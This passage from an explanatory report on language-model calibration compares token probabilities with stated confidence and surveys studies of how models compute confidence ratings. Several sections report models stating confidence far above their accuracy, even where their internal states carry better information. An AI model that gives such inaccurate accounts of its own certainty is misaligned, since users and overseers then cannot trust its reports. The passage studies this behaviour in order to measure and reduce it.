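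If the bias were only a sensible use of evidence, Gemma should also have shown some bias towards an answer from another model of similar size, but it showed none. Gemma didn't ignore other models in general, because when its own answer was hidden and a second model disagreed, it changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the ideal reasoner would have. The objection is more persuasive for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons privately before it answers, which also tended to keep visible answers and may have been partly justified in doing so.

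Consistency can also help the user. Someone who has started reading *Emma* gains little if the model switches its recommendation to *Pride and Prejudice* in the next message. The model can reasonably stand by its recommendation without suggesting that it had preferred *Emma* all along.

An explanation may be wrong about how the model reached an answer even when the answer deserves trust. Suppose the deleted working relied on a dictionary that defines a tomato as a fruit, but a later explanation cites the ovary of the flower instead. The model would be right to be confident in "No", but its stated reason would not be the one that led to the answer.

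## Token probability and stated confidence as two measures of certainty

Researchers commonly estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be right by reading the probabilities of the answer's tokens or by asking the model how sure it is. The two estimates can differ by 50 percentage points or more on the same answers. Often the model is overstating its confidence, but some of the difference would remain even if it reported its confidence perfectly, because token probability and stated confidence measure different things.

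### What each measure estimates

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, they multiply:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The product estimates how often the model would write exactly these tokens if asked the question many times at temperature 1. The product is very small for long answers, so many researchers take the $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the one-token answer "No" to the tomato question, the product and the geometric mean are both 0.48.

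Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. This number is also generated text, and how the network arrives at it is a separate question.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) lists a third kind of probability, which mixes the two methods. It is the probability of the token "True" in a verdict appended to the answer. This is a token probability, but it is meant to estimate correctness because the verdict judges the answer.

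The probability of the answer can also work as an estimate of correctness, most simply in a multiple-choice test where one letter is the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model's probabilities should be good estimates in this case. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering those probabilities to 0.6 would improve its predictions of real text on average, and training would probably make such an easy improvement.

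### Gaps that a perfect reporter would show

Outside multiple choice, one answer can have many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose a model gives these three replies probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18. The probability that it names Paris is the sum over all strings $z$ with that meaning:

$$P(\text{Paris} \mid q) = \sum_{z\,:\,z \text{ means Paris}} P(z \mid q) = 0.98$$

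If the sampler draws the full sentence, its token probability is 0.18, but a perfect reporter would state at least 98 percent confidence in the answer. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities doesn't remove this mismatch. If the sentence has six tokens and all the uncertainty is in the first, the geometric mean is $0.18^{1/6}$, or about 0.75, which is neither the probability of the sentence nor the probability of the answer.

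A question may also have several correct answers. Asked for a prime number below 10, a model might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each and be certain that all four are right. Similarly, in the Austen recommendation, *Emma* had a probability of 0.03, but a model could without contradiction be 80 percent sure that a new reader would enjoy it.

A token's probability can also be higher than the confidence the model should state. When GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" before working out whether a number was prime, a perfect reporter would have stated low confidence, however probable the token was. Written reasoning can also push the probability of the final answer close to 1, as it did after GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", without making the answer more likely to be right.

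To show that a model misreports its confidence, researchers need to know how often its answers are right, not just that its stated confidence differs from its token probabilities.

### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

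$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. A perfect ECE is zero, which means that accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions that, unlike the tomato question, have one correct answer. Each time the sampler draws an answer with a probability of 0.48, and 48 of the answers are right. Asked how sure it is, the model says 95 percent every time. All 100 answers fall into a single bin for each measure:

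$$\text{ECE}_{\text{token}} = |0.48 - 0.48| = 0 \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{stated}} = |0.48 - 0.95| = 0.47$$

The token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, while the stated confidence is 47 points too high. But neither measure helps a user pick out the 48 right answers, because each gives every answer the same score. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so both measures score 0.5 here.

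We now add 100 easier questions, on which each sampled answer has a probability of 0.97 and 97 answers are right. The table compares the token probabilities with three ways the model might state its confidence. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Confidence | Near ties | Easier questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
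|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Always states 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| States 90% or 99% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Always states 72.5% | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A model that states 90 percent for the near ties and 99 percent for the rest ranks its answers as well as the token probabilities do, although 90 percent is far too high for a near tie. A model that always states its overall accuracy, 72.5 percent, has an ECE of zero, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish one answer from another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about this weakness of ECE. The Brier score doesn't share it, because only the true probabilities minimise the expected score.

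### Comparisons on the same answers

Early results seemed to favour first token probability, then stated confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the probabilities of larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence chatbots stated as a number was often better calibrated than their probabilities. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the expected calibration error was 0.068 for ChatGPT's stated confidence and 0.140 for its probabilities. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.024 and 0.078.

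Tian and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities by sampling, however, because most of the chatbots didn't reveal token probabilities. They asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer, whatever the wording. This avoids the "Paris" problem, but ten samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.48 from one of 0.52. Stated confidence also wasn't always better calibrated. On science exam questions, Claude 1 had an ECE of 0.265 for a single stated number and 0.216 for the sampled estimate.

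More recent studies have taken token probabilities directly from open models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small chat models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question. They measured token-probability confidence as the chosen letter's share of the total probability for all valid letters, then asked the model to state its confidence as a decimal. Stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

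| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Llama comes closest to the worked example. Its token probabilities were low, roughly in line with its accuracy, but it typically said it was more than 80 percent sure. Gemma's token probabilities were also far too high, so they would have given a user only a slightly better warning than its stated confidence.

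*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding and got 75.5 percent right. Its stated confidence was closer to the true success rate, with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). Stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for log-probabilities.

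The difficulty of the questions probably accounts for much of the contrast. A model whose stated confidence is always 95 percent has an ECE of about 0.2 when it answers 75.5 percent of questions correctly, and about 0.72 when it answers 23 percent correctly. This fits Karmakar and Chatterjee's results on their four easier tests, where the difference between the two ECEs was usually close to zero or favoured stated confidence.

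The two measures can have similar AUROCs without containing the same information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues later showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Among the wrong answers, Gemma's earlier stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while log-probabilities did not (0.48). So stated confidence contains some information that the token probabilities don't. Gemma still endorsed 68 percent of its wrong answers.

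Hedging words are another possible signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and had a separate model judge how uncertain each response sounded, from words such as "probably" and "might". These judgements were better calibrated than either token probabilities or the models' stated confidence, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of this success was accidental for small models, which often ignored the instructions. The judge rated those responses as uncertain, and many of them were also wrong.

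### What outsiders can measure in commercial models

Commercial providers often withhold token probabilities, so outsiders can usually test only the strongest models' stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367.

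Not all models are overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. One type asked for facts a model could only guess, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Several of the stronger models gave their confidence as 25 percent on these questions but were right more often than that.

Models that state similarly high confidence on average can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated average confidences of 97.9 and 97.8 percent, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97.1 percent right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3 percent right.

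Developers could compare both measures on their own models, but they rarely publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Why studies disagree

Even for a fixed answer, the token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open chat models on each of four sets of questions. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and recalculated the token probability of the guess after different prompts.

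| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Answer:" in the model's turn | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Request for a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Request for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

These are geometric means over the answer's tokens, averaged over the 20 combinations. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which is higher than that of token probability in the first two rows and lower in the last two. Between the first row and the last, the gap between the two measures' ECEs changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of the gap itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the ranking of the two measures by ECE reversed, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

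The wording problem may explain much of this. A chatbot often answers a plain question with a full sentence, so a bare "Paris" is an unlikely start even if the model is sure of the city. Asking for a short guess removes most of the alternative wordings. The remaining uncertainty is then more about the answer, which would explain why the ranking improves as well as the average. In support of this account, the change of prompt had little effect on ECE for four of the five models when they had to choose a letter.

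An answer's token probability depends on the prompt, and no prompt gives the one true value. When a user asks why a chatbot said something, the relevant probability is the one the model computed in that conversation, because the sampler drew from that distribution. Kim and Kang likewise recommend taking the probability from the original prompt when a system uses it to decide whether to give an answer.

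Researchers also have to choose a formula for computing confidence from token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.30, the other three answer letters 0.10 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Its confidence in A is 0.30 if researchers use the raw probability, or 0.75 if they divide it by the total for the four letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, a Mistral model's ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066 with no change in its answers.

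Stated confidence also depends on wording. When Kim and Kang asked models to rate correct trivia answers, confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a name than for a listed alias. Correct answers scored only about 6 points higher than plausible wrong ones. With one version of the question prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable confidence on three of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five tests.

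### What post-training does to each measure

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, tends to make token probabilities less calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and chat versions of six models on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. Accuracy rose from the base to the chat version in all six, but so did the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities. ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.167 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

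One reason is that some post-training methods reward a different distribution. Suppose there are many questions that a model can't tell apart, and "Yes" is right for 52 percent of them. Let $x$ be the probability it gives to "Yes". Training on text minimises the average surprise, while reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer maximises the average reward:

$$\text{surprise} = -0.52 \ln x - 0.48 \ln(1-x) \qquad \text{reward} = 0.52x + 0.48(1-x)$$

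The surprise is lowest at $x = 0.52$, so minimizing it keeps the near tie. The reward simplifies to $0.48 + 0.04x$ and is highest at $x = 1$. Training on reward alone would therefore turn a near tie into near certainty, even though the model would have learned nothing new about the questions. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the effect.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea on three versions of a Mistral model, sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained to minimise surprise, were fairly well calibrated. A version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much less well calibrated. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes poorer calibration as a known effect of rewarding only right answers.

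The effect on stated confidence is less consistent. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pairs of base and chat models on three multiple-choice tests. From base to chat, the ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. Each cell lists the base model first and the chat model second.

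| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.077 → 0.115 |
| MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.005 → 0.059 |

The base model's average stated confidence was just under 50 percent on every test, and the chat model's was just over 90 percent. Neither average varied with the difficulty of the questions. The chat model looks better calibrated on the easy science test because its accuracy there happens to be close to 90 percent, and worse on MMLU because its accuracy there is further from 90 percent.

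This also helps explain why *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that post-training made stated confidence worse in all six models. In that experiment, each model rated four options one at a time, and three of the four were wrong. A model that gave every option 90 percent confidence would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test.

Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved the calibration of token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words in the Qwen3 family. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found the opposite for token probabilities, whose expected calibration error (ECE) more than tripled after post-training in two Qwen3 models. The studies used different exams and measured different tokens. Tao and colleagues averaged over the entire response, including brief reasoning, while the other study used only the answer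 letter.

Averaging token probabilities over a whole response can almost completely hide a near tie at the answer token. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the answer token has 0.48, the geometric mean is 0.983, compared with 0.990 if the answer token also had 0.99.

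## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

A user who got *Emma* might ask how likely a new reader is to enjoy it, and the model might write "90 percent". The network state that made "90" likely could be a trace of the original prediction, in which *Emma* had a probability of 0.03, or a judgement about the novel that the network formed after the title was in the text. The user can't tell which from the reply, but researchers can change the network's states and see which changes affect the rating.

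### Computed on request or stored in advance

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues asked when a model evaluates its answer. It might do so only when someone requests a rating, using the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it on request.

Most of their tests used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and short answers to trivia questions. They pasted each question and Gemma's answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break and an instruction to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. Three positions in this prompt matter here:

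- the prediction position, the last token before the answer, which produces the logits for the answer's first token
- the newline, the first token after the answer
- the rating position, the last token of the prompt, which produces the logits for the rating

At the newline, the network has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. If the state at the newline already shapes the rating, the network must have evaluated the answer before anyone asked it to. (The prompt did open by announcing an answer that the model had given earlier, which may have encouraged an evaluation.)

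### Changing the state at the newline

The first test was steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's state while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflects the rating rather than correctness. Adding this pattern at the newline raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the rating position, but only in layers 30 to 35, and it had no effect at the token just after the newline.

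Next they replaced the input for every answer token with an average over other answers, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. Then they restored the original state at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. Restoring the rating position near the top of the network recovered almost all of it, as expected, because that state produces the rating directly.

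The newline holds something like a rating that the network can apply to a different answer, rather than just the answer's content, from which the network would work out a rating later. Researchers tested this by transplanting newline states between questions. When a highly rated answer received the newline state of a poorly rated one, its rating fell, although the question and answer in the text had not changed. The reverse transplant raised ratings. Transplants between two answers with similar ratings also caused some disruption, but without the same shift up or down.

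### Tracing the route to the rating

These tests show where the information is but not how it gets there. Kumaran and colleagues therefore blocked one position from attending to another, across 12 layers at a time, and counted how often the rating changed. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Rating position reading the question and answer | about 10% |
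| Rating position reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Rating position reading the newline | up to about 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |
| Newline reading the answer | about 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |

The network seems to gather information from the answer tokens at the newline, then read it from the newline several layers later. If the network computed its rating on request, cutting the rating position off from the question and answer should have done the most damage, but it did no more damage than the control.

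The newline state is ready about 40 percent of the way up the network, so the rating position has many layers left in which to use it. The final prediction of the answer's first token is available to later tokens only near the top, where few layers remain.

The route through the newline isn't the only one, since blocking it left about four in five ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, which had more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the rating, blocking the direct link had no effect, probably because the tokens in between passed the information along, but stopping every later token from reading the newline changed about 20 percent of ratings. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, replacing the newline state with an average made no difference, because similar information had built up over the written reasoning and was about as strong at the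 last reasoning token as at the newline. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main mechanism, with others alongside it.

The stored state also comes from a second reading of the answer. The prompt that produced the answers put the rating instructions first, while the prompt for the experiments put them last. The results show that Gemma evaluates an answer when it reads one with the instructions last. It's reasonable to infer that it does the same while talking to a user, since the same network reads the same kind of text, but the experiments didn't use a live conversation.

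### The position that produced the answer

If a later rating draws on a near tie between "Yes" and "No", the model must either get that information from the prediction position, where it computed the probabilities, or calculate it again. Kumaran and colleagues tested the prediction position by steering its state, restoring it after damage and replacing it with an average. None of these changes affected Gemma's ratings, but the same changes at the newline had large effects on its ratings for the same questions.

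They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict the rating from a state. A probe explained about 20 percent of the variation in stated confidence across answers at the prediction position, and about 75 percent at the newline. So the prediction position contained some relevant information, but Gemma used little or none of it when giving a rating.

The three null results are not equally strong evidence. In the restoration test, the answer tokens stayed damaged, so even a network that compared its prediction with its answer would have failed to recover. Replacing the state with an average gives stronger evidence, because it removed the question-specific information at that point and the rating still didn't change. But the layers above could have rebuilt part of the prediction by reading the question again.

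In a separate analysis, Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence with six measures of the answer tokens' log probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the first and last values. Together, these explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence. The newline state explained a further 38 percent. This total is lower than the 75 percent above, probably because the two analyses fitted their probes with different settings. For comparison, a rating that Gemma had given the same answer in an earlier prompt explained 40 percent.

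The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a state in Gemma consists of 5,376 numbers and there are only six probability measures. The analysis shows that stated confidence is mostly not a readout of how probable the answer was. But the six measures leave out the probability of the runner-up, so the analysis doesn't directly test whether ratings respond to a near tie.

### First-order and second-order confidence

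Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about people. In a 2017 paper on how people evaluate their own decisions, Fleming and Daw distinguished first-order from second-order models of confidence. In a first-order model, the signal that drives a choice also sets the confidence in it. For example, someone judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting picks the direction with more evidence, and is more confident the more strongly the evidence favours it. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a partly separate signal that evaluates the choice.

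For a language model, the first-order signal would be the token probabilities. Write $X_{\text{act}}$ for the signal behind the answer and $X_{\text{eval}}$ for the signal behind the evaluation:

$$\text{first-order: } c = f(X_{\text{act}}) \qquad\qquad \text{second-order: } c = g(X_{\text{eval}})$$

The two signals in a second-order model usually agree, because they draw on the same knowledge. They can disagree because producing an answer is a different task from checking a finished one. Kumaran and colleagues, in their follow-up *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall the capital of Australia, say "Sydney", and then recognise that this is wrong.

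They argue that a purely first-order system could never conclude that its own answer was wrong. Under greedy decoding, the answer is by definition the one that scores highest on the first-order signal, so no other answer can score higher. A model that rejects its own greedy answers must be using something besides that signal.

The argument depends on greedy decoding. If the sampler has drawn *Emma* at 0.03, the first-order signal favours *Pride and Prejudice* at 0.97, and a system that could read this signal could detect that *Emma* was not its best answer. For unlikely draws, a first-order system would detect its "errors" more easily than a second-order one. It would also flag *Emma* as an error even though the novel is a good recommendation.

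### Which wrong answers a model rejects

In the follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma can judge its own answer to be wrong. When asked to check its trivia answers, the model endorsed 98 percent of the right ones, but also 68 percent of the wrong ones.

Since about three quarters of the answers were right, a rejection was justified roughly 84 percent of the time. An endorsement was much less informative, raising the chance that the answer was right only from 76 to 82 percent.

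Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.737), while token probability did not (0.481). A probe on the newline state predicted this better (0.892), even though the network computed that state before it reached the instruction to check the answer. Gemma's evaluation therefore contained information that its stated confidence did not convey.

When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it gave a different one 97 percent of the time, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. Neither stated confidence nor token probability predicted which corrections would succeed, and the newline probe did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.614. The original answers were decoded greedily, so the gains came from answers Gemma had ranked lower the first time, not from replacing an unlucky draw.

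These results support a second-order account, but the figure of 0.737 measures only how well one of the model's judgements predicts another, and both could share the same mistakes. Gemma rejected 32 percent of its wrong answers and only 2 percent of its right ones, which shows that its judgements are related to whether the answers are correct.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

A later study by Kumaran examined this reservation. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and in a separate step decided whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it and say "I don't know". Across eight model set-ups, including four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token-probability confidence, the gap was close to zero.

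Even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, it could still predict a model's decision to withhold an answer better than it predicts correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60 percent, for example, its stated confidence would predict the decision perfectly and correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran used the models without reasoning and removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted which answers a model would withhold, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

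So on these multiple-choice tests, any information that stated confidence adds to token probability is mostly about what the model will do next rather than about whether its answer is correct. This weakens the claim that the stored state is a good evaluation, but not the claim that it is an evaluation. An evaluation can be inaccurate and still probably predict later choices.

Kumaran also probed the activations of Gemma 4 31B at the first token after its answer, before the model had read anything about withholding answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, while the best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, these figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the signal that predicted the decision therefore appeared after the answer, as expected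 if the network evaluates a finished answer.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, directly compared the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence in three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and recorded the share that were right. They trained a probe to predict that share from the network's state at the end of the question. In a Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked, in a different prompt, how sure it was that it could answer.

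Each probe is a direction in the space of possible states. The cosine of the angle between two directions $w_a$ and $w_c$ measures how far they coincide:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a \rVert\, \lVert w_c \rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the Qwen model, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Kumaran similarly found a cosine of −0.01 in Gemma 4 between the direction for correctness and the direction for the decision to stand by an answer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains good information about its accuracy, but that its stated confidence doesn't reflect this information.

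Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, the size of a state in this Qwen model, two directions picked at random usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Perpendicular probes can also give identical readings, for example if the network stores the same number in two places and each probe reads a different copy. The behavioural evidence is stronger, because stated confidence often predicts accuracy poorly when a probe on the same network predicts it well.

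*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme case. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the model in the storage experiments, stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7 percent of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the first token's distribution separated them better, at 0.701, and probes on the network's states reached up to 0.837. Cacioli calls this a readout failure. The larger Gemma's stated confidence reached about 0.74 on questions from the same collection, but its prompt was more detailed, so a useful rating may depend on both model size and the wording of the request.

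Asking a model for an answer and a confidence rating together may make the rating even less reliable. Miao and Ungar subtracted the model's average state at low confidence from its average state at high confidence, then did the same for low and high accuracy. The cosine between the two differences was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. In the latter setting, the states that went with high confidence tended to resemble those that went with wrong answers.

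The accuracy signal in these experiments concerns the question rather than the particular answer, because it comes from the model's state before the answer is sampled. If a model gets a question right in 26 of 50 samples, the probe's output should be about 0.52 whether the next answer is right or wrong. A model that passed this signal on perfectly would convey how hard the question was for it, but not whether it was likely to sample that answer.

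### Components that push confidence up

Part of the gap between accuracy and stated confidence comes from components that raise the rating whatever the question. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for them in two models with three billion parameters. A model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure its leaning before it wrote the number, they compared the logits $u_c$ of six high ratings with those of six low ones:

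$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\,\in\,\{70,75,80,85,90,99\}} u_c \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c\,\in\,\{0,10,15,20,25,30\}} u_c$$

The researchers took wrong answers that the model had rated highly and replaced each with the correct answer. In many cases $D$ fell sharply. They then traced which connections in the network carried the difference. Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the tendency towards high ratings. The most important components were in the middle and upper layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

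Zhao and colleagues used other replacements to check whether a network that rates the truth lower than its own mistake might be detecting truth but getting the sign wrong. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked about the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
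| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount every time. The components responsible for the drop responded to whether the text contained the model's own answer, and hardly at all to whether that answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues kept only the questions on which inserting the correct answer lowered confidence, so the result applies only to those. On others, inserting the correct answer raised confidence, and a different set of components was responsible.

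The replacements were presumably less probable than the answer the model had given, so a rating that followed the answer's probability would fall in much the same way. This doesn't contradict the null results at Gemma's prediction position. A network that evaluates a finished answer can rate "priest" lower than "architect" without retrieving its earlier prediction, because the same knowledge that made "architect" probable also raises its rating.

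### What greedy answers leave untested

Both Gemma studies of storage and error detection used only greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Their data could therefore include the more probable of two nearly tied tokens, such as "Yes" at 0.52, but not "No" at 0.48 or anything like *Emma*.

Greedy decoding affects the figure of 10 percent because it removes every case in which the model gave an improbable answer when another was far more probable, and a correlation depends on how widely the measurements vary. If the answers had been sampled and had included tokens with a probability of 3 percent, token probability might have explained more of the variation in stated confidence, or the relationship might have been just as weak.

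The closest evidence comes from another test in the error-detection study, in which Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma another model's wrong answers to 1,929 questions and asked whether "the candidate's answer" was correct. They measured performance by $d'$, which is zero if a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the model gets better at telling them apart. It was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers in the main experiment, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from the other model and 5.08 for absurd ones. Gemma can evidently reject answers it would have been unlikely to give.

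An unlikely sampled token differs from these answers in two ways: it appears in the model's own turn, where a visible answer tends to raise confidence, and it may be correct. The candidate answers were all false, so Gemma could have rejected them from its knowledge of the facts, without any information about how probable they had been.

The studies that did use random sampling don't settle the matter either. Kumaran sampled the reasoning models' answers at a temperature of 0.8, but did not analyse improbable answers separately. Miao and Ungar sampled at temperature 1, but asked for confidence in a prompt that contained no answer.

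A direct test would sample many replies to questions with several good answers, then compare the confidence a model states in the likely and unlikely ones. In the Austen example, if stated confidence reflects how the model chose the title, *Emma* should get a far lower rating than *Pride and Prejudice*. If it reflects an evaluation of the finished answer, the two ratings should be close, since both novels suit a new reader. The experiments on Gemma make the second outcome more likely. In that case "90 percent" could be a sincere and even accurate judgement of *Emma*, but it would not show the user that the model would recommend the other book 97 times in 100.

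## Ways to make the explanation reflect the distribution

A user who sees "90 percent" beside *Emma* may want to know how likely the model was to recommend that novel, or whether the recommendation is good. Saved token probabilities and repeated sampling show how likely the model was to recommend it. Most methods that train or adjust stated confidence try to better estimate the chance that an answer is right, and they can succeed without showing how likely the model was to give that answer.

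### Recording the probabilities

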